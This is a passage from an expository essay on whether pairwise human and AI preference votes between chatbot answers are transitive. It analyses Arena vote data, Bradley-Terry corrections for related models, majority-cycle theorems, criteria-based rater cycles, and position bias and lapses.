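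Their main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They labelled each pair of models before looking at its votes. The pairs with at least 50 non-tied votes included 17 pairs of versions, 49 pairs of sizes and 119 other pairs from the same lab. They then added a multiplier k to Bradley-Terry for each kind of pair:

log [ p(A,B) / p(B,A) ] = k × [ s(A) − s(B) ]

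The multiplier k is 1 by definition for unrelated models. It was estimated at 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different-sized models of the same generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

Llama 3, for example, came in a large version with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. Judging by their results against the same other models, the large one should beat the small one 60.3% of the time. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them.

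A simpler check, which fits no multipliers, gives the same result. Bakshi and colleagues predicted the log-odds for each pair of models from their results against shared opponents, then compared the predictions with the direct votes. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds averaged 0.99 times the predicted ones, almost exactly the ratio of 1 expected under Bradley-Terry. The ratio was 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

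Ties could have distorted these results, because they are more common between related models. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The table shows how the multipliers change under different treatments of ties and some of the other checks.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
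| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| New scores for every model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer models, April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The multiplier for versions depends a good deal on how we treat ties, but it stays above 1. Another concern is that Arena shows new models very often just after release, frequently against their predecessors. We use weekly scores and drop launch weeks to address this.

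The last row comes from a separate release with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Its three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but there is too little data to establish each one separately. The replication supports the general pattern more than the exact figures.

### How similarity can break SST

Suppose model A scores 0.5 higher than A′, an earlier version of the same model. This is about the average gap between related models in these data. Suppose also that an unrelated model B is slightly worse than A′.

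| Comparison | Score gap | Multiplier | Share of votes for the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A′ | 0.50 | 1.37 | 66.5% |
| A′ against B | 0.05 | 1 | 51.2% |
| A against B | 0.55 | 1 | 63.4% |

A beats A′ more often than it beats B, although A′ is better than B. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires A to beat B at least 66.5% of the time, so these votes violate it. They satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST), because the majority in each of the three pairs follows the order A, A′, B.

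The same violation occurs whenever B trails A′ by less than 37% of the gap between A and A′. Here, 37% of the gap is 0.185, or about 32 points on the Elo scale that leaderboards often use. A leaderboard with more than a hundred models will often include an unrelated model that close. Detecting the violation in one particular triple is much harder, because we would need about 3,000 non-tied votes on each of the two pairs to have an 80% chance of telling 66.5% from 63.4%.

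This is Si's model again, with k equal to one divided by the difficulty of the pair, so this kind of similarity can't produce a cycle. The difficulties are 0.73 for versions, 0.79 for sizes, 0.89 for one lab and 1 for unrelated models. Any two add up to more than the largest, so Si's condition for moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) also holds. With multipliers of this size, pooled votes can therefore violate SST but not MST or WST.

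### Why would similar models be easier to tell apart?

Bakshi and colleagues explain the pattern with Thurstone's model. If two models write alike, a voter's random errors in judging their answers should be similar too. A voter who dislikes long bulleted lists, for example, will mark down both models. Her dislike cancels out when she compares them with each other, but still counts when she compares either with B.

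If the errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the probability of choosing A over B is

p(A,B) = Φ( [ s(A) − s(B) ] / [ σ √(2 − 2ρ) ] )

A higher correlation makes the denominator smaller, so the same score gap produces a more lopsided vote. If errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 between versions, and the other two multipliers imply 0.37 and 0.20. If errors for unrelated models instead have a correlation of 0.3, the three correlations between versions become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

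Ratings by individual people fit this account. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating and checked whether the remaining differences were correlated between models. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for sizes of the same model and 0.33 for other models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. The figure for versions is based on only two pairs.

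The effect also depends on how similar the text of the answers is. In the 2025 release, the multiplier rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and the family labels added almost no information beyond that similarity. In a 2024 release, similar formatting was the best predictor, but the family labels still added information. Similarity of meaning predicted less than wording or formatting in both releases. This pattern fits Thurstone's explanation better than Xing's, since limited attention should make near-copies harder to tell apart and bring the votes closer to even.

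### Differences between prompts could have the same effect

Arena's scores describe models across many prompts, so we can't conclude from them that similarity affects how a person compares two particular answers. Sibling models tend to be good and bad at the same tasks, and this alone can make the votes between them more lopsided.

Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half ask for letters, and votes on each kind follow Bradley-Terry with their own scores. A scores 0.5 higher than its sibling A′ on both kinds. A scores 2.5 higher than B on code but 1.5 lower on letters. When we pool the prompts, A beats A′ 62% of the time, A′ and B are even, and A beats B only 55% of the time. The pooled votes violate SST, which requires A to beat B at least 62% of the time here, although the votes on each kind of prompt satisfy it.

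Bakshi and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping prompts into 20 topics and letting each model's score vary by topic. The multipliers didn't shrink. But the topics were broad, and models can differ a lot within a topic like programming.

Their experiment with three answers at once makes the problem clearer. It tests a prediction that economists illustrate with buses. If commuters choose between a car and a red bus, adding an otherwise identical blue bus should take riders from the red bus, not the car. Likewise, adding a near-copy of A to a choice between A and B should take votes mostly from A. But under Luce's choice axiom, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets, the odds of A against B shouldn't depend on the third answer.

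Arena never shows three answers at once, so the researchers used four language models as judges. Eight other models answered 200 Arena prompts, and the judges made 138,400 choices from sets of two or three answers. The log-odds of choosing model B's answer over model A's were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the third answer came from a sibling of A than when it came from an unrelated model of similar strength. That difference would move an even split between A and B to 52.5% for B.

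But the researchers got this result by pooling choices over prompts. When they compared choices within each prompt, the shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. It was clear for two of the four judges and absent for the others. Much of the pooled effect may therefore come from siblings doing well on the same prompts. These judges were also not people, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a human rater would choose.

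The best data on how people compare answers to a single prompt are the comparisons OpenAI released with its 2020 work on summaries. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a similar statistical model to 177,467 of them. The multiplier for two summaries from the same model was 1.17, but 1.02 in the training data alone. People's choices were also less decisive when the summaries had more similar content, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers consider this test inconclusive.

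### Do corrections and cycle models predict votes better?

If Arena's models really beat each other in circles, a method that allows circles should predict votes better than Bradley-Terry does. Bakshi and colleagues compared how well several methods predicted held-back votes, which were a random fifth of the votes in one test, every vote on a fifth of the pairs in another, and the most recent votes in a third.

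One of the methods was a general preference model, which gives each chatbot four extra numbers so that it can be strong against some rivals and weak against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Prediction error was measured in thousandths of a nat, a unit of information. Guessing that a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely would give an error of 1,099, and plain Bradley-Terry with ties gives about 1,050. The most flexible methods, including the general preference model, reduced the Bradley-Terry error by at most 0.2 and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs that were not in their training data.

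So the models on Arena show little sign of large, stable cycles. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a significant cycle, because a real circular pattern of any size should have helped to predict new votes. But we can't tell from this whether individual voters' preferences are transitive, because their cycles can cancel out when we add their votes together.

A correction for related models did better with only six extra parameters, but it improved the score by only about 1, nearly all of it from predicting ties. The multipliers mainly helped with the odds between related models. Plain scores put these odds about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers roughly halved that error. When the correction learned from the 2024 votes was applied unchanged to the 2025 models, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

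The correction barely changes the leaderboard. The average model moves by 2.2 Elo points, no model moves by more than 8, and no pair of siblings swaps places. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the overall order. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations with 1,000 votes, estimates of that win rate had a typical error of 1.5 percentage points when they came from direct comparisons of the two versions. The error was 3 points when they came from votes against other models, and most of it would remain however many votes the lab collected.

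### Cycles in Arena's preference matrices

Cycles do occur in tables of pooled win rates. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined seven such tables in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*. Four came from Arena's leaderboards for text, images, vision and search, one from the 33,000 Arena conversations, and two from another site that compares image and video generators. SST failed in all seven and WST in four. But every table had a Condorcet winner, a model that beat each of the others more than half the time.

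In the vision table, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three, so the cycle didn't affect first place. Two of the three are from the Gemini family, but similarity alone can't explain the cycle, since a multiplier on the gap between two models never changes which one is ahead.

The image table shows how weak the evidence for a cycle can be. Among its eight models, labelled A to H, B beat D with 52% of votes, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. This is the only cycle without a tie among the table's 56 triples. Model A beat every other model with at least 60% of votes.

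Gharat and colleagues don't report how many votes are behind each cell. For the three tables that didn't come from Arena's leaderboards, they required only one comparison per pair, so some cells could rest on a single vote. These counts matter because the margins are so small. By the likelihood-ratio test described earlier, a cycle whose smallest majority is 51% becomes significant only with about 6,800 votes on each pair, and we would need more because the cycle was picked out of 56 triples.

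The SST violations could also be due to chance. A beat D with 63% of votes and D beat C with 52%, but A beat C with only 60%. With a few hundred votes per pair, random variation would produce a three-point gap quite often. These tables therefore don't establish that SST or WST fails in the long run. Bakshi and colleagues provide better evidence against SST because they combined many pairs into one test.

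We can be more confident about the Condorcet winner in some tables than in others. In the image table, the winner leads every rival by 10 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance unless the cells hold very few votes.

### Do majority cycles become inevitable with enough responses?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even if every labeler is perfectly transitive. They assume that at least three labelers each hold a strict ranking of n responses to a prompt, and that the labelers draw these rankings independently. The probability that some majority cycle exists is then at least

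1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

If every ranking is equally likely, a majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the groups are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 129 responses, it is at least 91%.

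This is a weak condition, though, because a single cycle among the 349,504 triples of 129 responses would satisfy the theorem. Liu, Long and colleagues also estimated that majorities form a cycle among three responses about 6% of the time if the shares of people who hold each of the six possible rankings are picked at random.

If all rankings were equally likely, no response would be better than any other, which is clearly false on Arena. The theorem also covers the more realistic Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and better responses tend to rank higher with each labeler. The weights must stay within fixed limits as responses are added, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

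In the Luce model, the probability that a labeler ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The majorities of a very large crowd must therefore follow the order of the weights, and cycles can arise only when a small group of labelers happens to be unrepresentative. For example, three responses with weights 7, 3 and 2 give the probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.778 used in earlier sections. Three labelers produce a majority cycle 2.7% of the time, but with 100 labelers the chance is practically zero.

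So the theorem is most relevant when three or five people judge many responses to one prompt. It doesn't predict cycles among AI models with thousands of votes per pair, unless people's tastes differ in ways that one set of weights can't describe. Such differences surely exist, but the Arena results suggest that they rarely outweigh the differences in quality that most voters agree on. Votes between unrelated AI models follow Bradley-Terry closely on average, and statistical models that allow cycles barely improve predictions.

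The same paper proves that, under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers the probability falls roughly as 1/√n, and with many labelers it falls almost as fast as 1/n. All seven tables that Gharat and colleagues examined have a Condorcet winner. They don't strictly test the theorem, because they compare small sets of models across prompts, while the theorem concerns responses to one prompt. But we would expect these winners if large numbers of voters broadly agree about which model is best.

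The assumption of strict rankings doesn't match Arena either, since voters call a tie in about a third of votes. The theorem also assumes that each voter's preferences are transitive, which we can't check from Arena votes.

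## Can competing criteria lead a careful rater in a circle?

A rater can produce a cycle without making a mistake. Suppose the rater who compared three answers about inflation cares about accuracy, tone and brevity. A is accurate but dry, B is chatty and C is very short. She ranks them as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Tone | B | C | A |
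| Brevity | C | A | B |

A rater compares answers on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever wins on more criteria. If A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and brevity, her choices form a circle. She will repeat them if her rankings on each criterion stay the same. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with three criteria in place of three voters.

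A rater who adds up scores with fixed weights can't go in a circle, because each answer has the same total in every comparison. Suppose the best answer on each criterion gets 3 points, the middle one 2 and the worst 1. If accuracy counts four times, tone twice and brevity once, A totals 16, B 15 and C 11. Other weights may change the order but can't create a cycle. With equal weights, all three answers total 6, so the rater has no preference.

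Counting how many criteria each output wins can produce a cycle because it ignores the size of each difference. A is two places behind B on tone, but that counts no more than its one-place lead on accuracy. Requiring a bigger majority doesn't rule out cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988) that someone who prefers an option only if it wins on at least 11 of 12 criteria can still have cyclic preferences among 12 options.

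If the rankings on three criteria were random and independent, 1 in 18 triples of answers would have this circular pattern, the same as for three voters. But an answer that is better on one criterion is often better on the others too, which should make the pattern rarer.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted that people who judge by numerous criteria would have circular preferences. In his informal experiment, described by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 62 students chose between imaginary marriage partners whose intelligence, looks and wealth followed the same pattern as the table above. Seventeen (27%) made circular choices, all in the direction that counting criteria predicts. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of all 17 going the same way would be about 1 in 65,000. Unequal error rates could also make cycles favor one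 direction, so this doesn't prove that the students counted. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence alone.

### Adding up differences

Tversky proposed a more general model, the additive-difference model. The rater compares two answers on one criterion at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. She chooses A over B if

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₙ(dₙ) > 0

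where dᵢ is A's lead over B on criterion i, which is negative if A is behind. Each φᵢ is a rising function that converts the lead into its importance. A lead matters equally whichever answer has it, so φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d).

If every φ is linear, doubling a lead doubles its importance. The sum is then the difference between two weighted totals, so the rater is transitive. She may not be transitive if the importance of a lead isn't proportional to its size. The table applies three versions of the model to the inflation answers, with equal weights and the scores of 3, 2 and 1. Square roots and squares keep the sign of the lead.

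| Comparison | Lead on accuracy | Lead on tone | Lead on brevity | Sum of leads | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +0.59 | −2 |
| B against C | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +0.59 | −2 |
| C against A | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.59 | −2 |

With square roots, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and squares reverse all three choices. In both cases she considers every criterion and makes no errors.

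Tversky proved when the model guarantees transitivity:

- With one criterion, it always does.
- With two criteria, it does only if φ₁ and φ₂ have the same shape, apart from a change of scale.
- With three or more, it does only if every φ is linear.

Two criteria are less likely to lead a rater in a circle than three or more, because applying the same curve to the leads on both criteria doesn't change which lead is larger. For example, if answer A leads on accuracy and answer B leads on tone, a rater who takes the square root of both leads will still pick the answer with the larger lead.

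The theorem guarantees a cycle somewhere among all the answers the rater could see, but not in every set of three. In the example, the answers have equal totals, so even a slight curve produces a cycle. If A's accuracy score rises from 3 to 6, the square-root rater picks A over C, and her choices follow the order A, B, C. So these cycles are most likely among answers that are about equally good overall but have different strengths.

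Tversky also extended the model to choice probabilities by making p(A,B) increase with the sum. With three or more criteria, a rater who satisfies weak stochastic transitivity (WST) for all possible answers must then add linearly, and therefore also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity (SST). So the extended model doesn't describe a rater who always has a clear order but violates SST because some pairs are harder to compare.

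People have good reasons to compare options this way. Judging which of two answers is more accurate is easier than weighing accuracy against tone, and a rater can ignore criteria on which the answers are about equal. Tversky doubted that the resulting cycles are necessarily irrational. He thought such methods were approximations that usually work well, and noted that he had designed his experiments to make them fail.

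### Ignoring small differences

Tversky built those experiments around a simpler rule, the lexicographic semiorder. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) describe it as applying criteria in order until one separates the options by more than a fixed threshold, then choosing by that criterion.

Suppose a rater compares three summaries of a long report. Accuracy matters most to her, but she knows she can miscount errors, so when two summaries differ by only one or two errors, she picks the shorter one.

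| Summary | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 100 |
| Y | 4 | 200 |
| Z | 2 | 300 |

She picks X over Y because they are only two errors apart and X is shorter. She picks Y over Z for the same reason. But X has four more errors than Z, so she picks Z over X.

This could mislead a developer who compares each new version of a chatbot only with the last one. A version that writes summaries like Z would lose to one that writes them like Y, which would lose to one that writes them like X. The rater would approve both changes, yet prefer the original to the final version. Tversky describes a car buyer who does the same. He adds one accessory after another to a $2,089 car because each seems worth its price, until the car costs $2,593. He then realises that he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras.

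With more summaries, the threshold determines which triples cycle. Suppose there are five summaries, numbered from shortest to longest, each with two fewer errors than the one before. Ranyard and colleagues worked out the cycles for five equally spaced gambles, and the same pattern applies here.

| Largest difference in errors she ignores | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5 |
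| 4 | 1-2-4, 1-3-4, 1-3-5, 2-3-5, 2-4-5 |
| 6 | 1-2-5, 1-3-5, 1-4-5 |
| 8 | None, because she always picks the shorter summary |

In the second row, five of the ten triples are circular, which is the most possible with five responses. A rater who applies a sensible rule without error can therefore have a coefficient of consistence of zero.

Ranyard and colleagues' gradual model, in which the rater's leaning shifts steadily from one criterion to the other as the differences grow, predicts the same circular triples. So we can't tell from a cycle alone whether a rater ignored small differences or weighed everything. The sizes of the choice probabilities can help, and the gradual model fitted significantly better than the threshold model for about a fifth of the participants in their five gambling datasets.

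The evidence that people follow semiorders is weak. Birnbaum (2010) tested whether two changes, each too small to reverse a choice on its own, could reverse it together. For example, a rater might stick with the more accurate answer if the other one were friendlier, or if it were shorter, but switch if it were both. A semiorder doesn't allow this, because accuracy has already decided the choice. Across four studies of gambles, Birnbaum found that most people combine attributes, and very few showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of the semiorder. These results count against threshold rules. The additive-difference model lets people combine attributes, but another of Birnbaum's findings counts against it. Most people showed interactions between the chance of winning and the prizes, meaning that changing something both gambles had in common could reverse their preference.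 The model rules this out, because whatever two options have in common adds nothing to the sum.

### When the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair

A rater might instead judge each pair of answers by the criterion on which they differ most. In the inflation example, A and B differ most on tone, so she picks B. B and C differ most on brevity, so she picks C. A and C differ most on accuracy, so she picks A. Her choices form a cycle in the opposite direction to those of the rater who counts criteria.

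She might also focus on the elements that two answers share. In a study by Slovic and MacPhillamy, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite, people gave a criterion more weight when both options had a score on it than when only one did. AI answers often contain different elements, so a rater could easily do the same. Suppose one answer has an excellent example and a mediocre summary, a second has a mediocre example and an excellent table, and a third has an excellent summary and a mediocre table. If she compares only the element that two answers share, she will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

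The raters in these examples attend to different criteria depending on which pair they are comparing, so their choices form a cycle even if they judge all three pairs within a few minutes. They have no clear order of preference even at a single moment, unlike a rater whose priorities change from day to day.

### How can we tell these cycles from random error?

All these rules predict a high number of cycles, as well as which triples will be circular and in which direction. They also predict that the same cycles will return when the rater judges the pairs again. By contrast, random error in a Bradley-Terry rater produces cycles in both directions equally often, and any particular cycle is unlikely to recur.

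We do need to predict the circular triples in advance. Tversky, citing H. William Morrison, gives the share of triples that are circular for someone who is as intransitive as possible. For an odd number of options k, it is

(k + 1) / [ 4(k − 2) ]

This share is 50% for five answers but only 29% for 21, and it approaches 25%, the rate expected from coin flips, as the number of answers grows. With many answers, the overall cycle rate therefore can't distinguish a perfectly systematic rater from a random one. Tversky recommends using a few well-chosen options and repeating them many times.

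For AI outputs, researchers would first ask the rater to judge each answer on each criterion. They could then choose triples like A, B and C, record which direction they expect her cycle to run under each rule, and have her compare the pairs several times. They would have to analyse raters individually, because if half of them count criteria and the other half follow the largest difference, their cycles will split evenly between the two directions and look like noise.

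A prediction about a cycle's direction can also fail, which makes it a useful test. Butler and Pogrebna built their lotteries around a rule much like counting criteria, but cycles in the opposite direction outnumbered the predicted ones by about 19 to 7.

### Cycles built from ratings of AI answers

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built four sets of circular preferences between AI answers using UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated feedback on chatbot answers. They named each link in a cycle after a criterion. One cycle runs from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness and back to honesty. The names suggest that a different criterion decides each link, as in the examples above.

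A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these sets predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% of the choices correctly, while a model that can represent cycles predicted every choice correctly in all four sets. Bradley-Terry gives each answer a single score, which can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so its maximum accuracy would be 66.7% if all three comparisons counted equally.

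UltraFeedback's ratings come from AI, although Zhang and colleagues describe the choices as human preferences. The researchers also selected the cycles on purpose, so the datasets can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur. The datasets do show that real AI answers can be arranged in a circle by changing the criterion, and that a one-score model then fails, but they don't show that any person changes criteria in this way.

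### How often do criteria conflict in real comparisons?

If one answer is usually better on every criterion, competing criteria can't cause many cycles. The best data on this come from *The State of HUMAINE*, by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Each participant talks to two anonymous AI models about a topic of their choice, then compares them on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and ethics, and picks an overall winner. The data up to June 2026 cover 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States.

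Prolific found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings, so the ratings mostly rise and fall together. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which people form one overall impression and largely repeat it when they rate each aspect.

The factor analysis doesn't rule out circular preferences. A rater who forms one impression of each model has nothing to trade off, but the analysis describes how ratings go together within one comparison, not whether a person's choices are consistent across several. Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and each time rates the winner higher on all four aspects. One factor would explain all the variance in her ratings even though her choices are circular.

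Prolific's breakdown of individual votes is more useful. It sorted 48,864 clear votes by how the four aspects related to the overall choice.

| Type of vote | Share | How the four aspects relate to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | All favour the winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | About 41% | Some favour the winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | About 17% | At least one favours the loser |

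In the additive-difference model, a cycle can occur only if criteria conflict in all three comparisons. If A were at least as good as B on every criterion, it would do at least as well as B against C, so a rater who picked B over C would also pick A over C. If a rater's triples resemble these votes, at most 17% of the triples could produce such a cycle. If conflicts occurred independently, only about 0.5% of triples would have a conflict in all three pairs.

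This limit doesn't apply to a rater who reports small differences as ties. The rater with the three summaries would call X and Y equally accurate, and Y and Z too. Those two votes would count as focus votes, and only Z against X would count as a flip. Her cycle needs only one visible conflict, so the 17% figure is compatible with many threshold cycles. The halo effect could also hide conflicts if people choose a winner first and then adjust their other ratings to match.

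People seem to have stable habits in how they decide. Prolific sorted the votes into finer patterns within these three types, and the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons repeated a pattern about 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Some people may therefore be much more prone to cycles than others. People were also less satisfied after a flip, rating their likelihood of using the winner again at 4.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.52 after a sweep. If lower satisfaction means a closer choice, the comparisons most likely to produce real cycles are also the ones where random error is most common.

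How much of this is random error is unknown. Prolific could predict the winner from the conversations only 66% of the time, and says the rest may be a signal its methods missed or variation within each person. Separating the two would take a test-retest study, which Prolific has not run. It suggests that the match between 66% accuracy and 65% of variance is probably not a coincidence, but it may well be one, because the two numbers measure different things. Guessing would give 50% accuracy while explaining none of the variance.

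### Would a fixed rubric help?

A rubric tells raters which criteria to use and how to combine them. It should reduce random error if raters would otherwise think about accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next. In Feng and colleagues' tests, language models gave fewer contradictory judgments when they wrote down criteria first, but the study didn't test this with people.

But some natural-sounding rubrics would create cycles. "Choose the answer that is better on most of these criteria" is the counting rule. "Choose the more accurate answer, or the shorter one if they are about equally accurate" is a lexicographic semiorder. A rater who follows either instruction perfectly will go in a circle on some sets of answers, and will do so every time she sees them. Such a rubric could raise both test-retest agreement and the number of real cycles, so better agreement wouldn't prove that raters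 had become more transitive.

The safest rubric has raters score each answer once on each criterion, then adds the scores with fixed weights. This guarantees an order, but raters lose the direct comparison that makes small differences easier to see. The order also may not reflect how the rater would choose. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that valuing options separately can hide a real cycle, and that comparing them directly can distort a real order.

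Another approach is to show raters their own cycles and let them reconsider. Tversky cites MacCrimmon's 1965 study of business executives as evidence that people who see such a conflict tend to change their choices to make them transitive. Bar-Hillel and Margalit say that people can weigh one criterion against another, and are more willing to do so once they realise they are in a circle. A developer who did this should also keep the original choices, because the revised ones can't show how often raters go in a circle without help.

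## How do fatigue, order and context make a rater inconsistent?

A rater can also contradict herself because of fatigue, which answer she read first, or what she read just before the comparison. Some of these causes only make her choices noisier. Others can produce a cycle that recurs whenever we repeat the comparisons, even though she has a clear order of preference.

### Answering at random

The simplest cause is a lapse, when the rater doesn't take in the answers and picks one at random. If she lapses with probability L, and otherwise picks A over B with probability p, she picks A overall with probability

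(1 − L)p + L/2

This differs from 1/2 by (1 − L)(p − 1/2), so lapses move the probability toward 1/2 but never past it. Unless she answers some pair at random every time, she still picks the answer she prefers more than half the time. Lapses alone therefore never break weak stochastic transitivity (WST), even if she lapses more on some pairs than on others.

If the lapse rate is the same for every pair, strong stochastic transitivity (SST) also still holds, because lapses shrink every probability toward 1/2 in the same proportion. But Bradley-Terry no longer holds. With a lapse rate of 20%, no answer can win more than 90% of the time, however good it is. A rater who would otherwise pick A over B and B over C 90% of the time will do so 82% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, she would then pick A over C 95% of the time, but she actually does so 89% of the time.

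A lapse rate that rises with the length of the outputs can break SST. Suppose a rater who is paying attention picks A over B with probability 0.80, B over C with probability 0.59 and A over C with probability 0.85, which fits Bradley-Terry. A and C are very long and B is short, so she lapses and guesses at random on 40% of comparisons between A and C, but never on the other two pairs. Her probability of picking A over C drops to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.71, below the 0.80 that SST requires. Any lapse rate above about 14% on that pair would violate SST, but moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) would hold up to about 74%.

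The 40% is invented. No study seems to have measured how often people lapse on long AI answers compared with short ones, but we can roughly estimate how often they lapse overall from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026). In that study, people scored pairs of chatbot answers, which half of them read and half heard as synthetic speech. Each session began with an attention check in which one of the two answers was nonsense, and 5 of the 53 readers preferred the nonsense. Someone picking at random would prefer it only half the time, so if lapses explain the failures, the lapse rate was about 19%. With so few people, it could be anywhere from about 6% to 40%.

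Lapses cause cycles when each pair is judged only once. A rater with a fixed order and a 20% lapse rate will produce a cycle in 9% of triples. In the three-day retest, people agreed with themselves 68% of the time, and the lapse rate would have to be 40% for lapses alone to explain that.

### Favoring the answer that comes first

A preference for one position is a bigger problem than a lapse, because it can push a rater's probability of choosing the answer she ranks higher below 1/2. Suppose she ranks A slightly above B and B slightly above C, with each gap 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. When two answers are equally good, she picks the first one 60% of the time. She sees each pair in only one order, with A before B, B before C, and C before A.

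| Choice | Without position bias | In the one order shown | Averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.5% | 62.4% | 52.4% |
| B over C | 52.5% | 62.4% | 52.4% |
| A over C | 55.0% | 44.9% | 54.8% |

In the order shown, the rater usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle is false, but it will recur whenever the study repeats the pairs in the same order. More data won't remove it, and a test that relies on repetition will count it as real.

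Choosing a random order for each pair and keeping it only partly solves the problem. A quarter of triples will still have a circular layout like this one. In the rest, position bias favors a particular ranking of the three answers, which could hide a real cycle.

The solution is to show each pair to the same rater equally often in both orders. If her bias is the same for every pair, her probability of choosing an answer, averaged over the two orders, still rises with the gap in scores and equals 1/2 when there is no gap. The earlier argument for SST relies only on those two facts, so a balanced design preserves both SST and WST. If her bias is stronger on some pairs, perhaps those with long answers, her averaged probabilities can violate SST but not WST. Balancing the order only across raters corrects the pooled votes but leaves each person's choices as biased as before.

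Studies of people judging AI text have found only small position effects, which tend to favor the second answer. Broukhim and colleagues presented answers one after the other and found that people scored the second one 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no clear difference between text and speech. An effect this small would matter mainly in near-ties, because readers' scores for the two answers typically differed by 34 points when they named a winner and by about 3 when they called a tie.

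In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human choices between AI responses, annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. But according to the paper, stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Researchers did randomize positions in the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), and there people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the AI judges in that study, chose it more than 60% of the time. The even split among people comes from pooled votes, though, so it could also occur if some raters favored the first response and others the second.

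Showing the same pair in both orders is more informative. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI evaluators in several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the order flipped. People's choices matched across the two orders more than 90% of the time on average. A choice based only on position would change when the order flipped, so position alone can have decided fewer than one pair in ten. These averages are for whole languages, so a few annotators could still be strongly biased.

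### When standards drift

Raters' standards can change during a session or between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators labelled passages over several days without knowing that 80 of them were repeats. One kept the same label on 61 of the 80 and the other on 67. In two consecutive batches labelled on different days, the second annotator called 5.6% and then 10.0% of passages from 2026 papers "annoying", though the rate was flat within each batch.

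Pairwise comparison largely protects against drift in a rater's strictness. A rater who becomes stricter will mark down both answers in a pair, so the change cancels out, but a change in her priorities doesn't.

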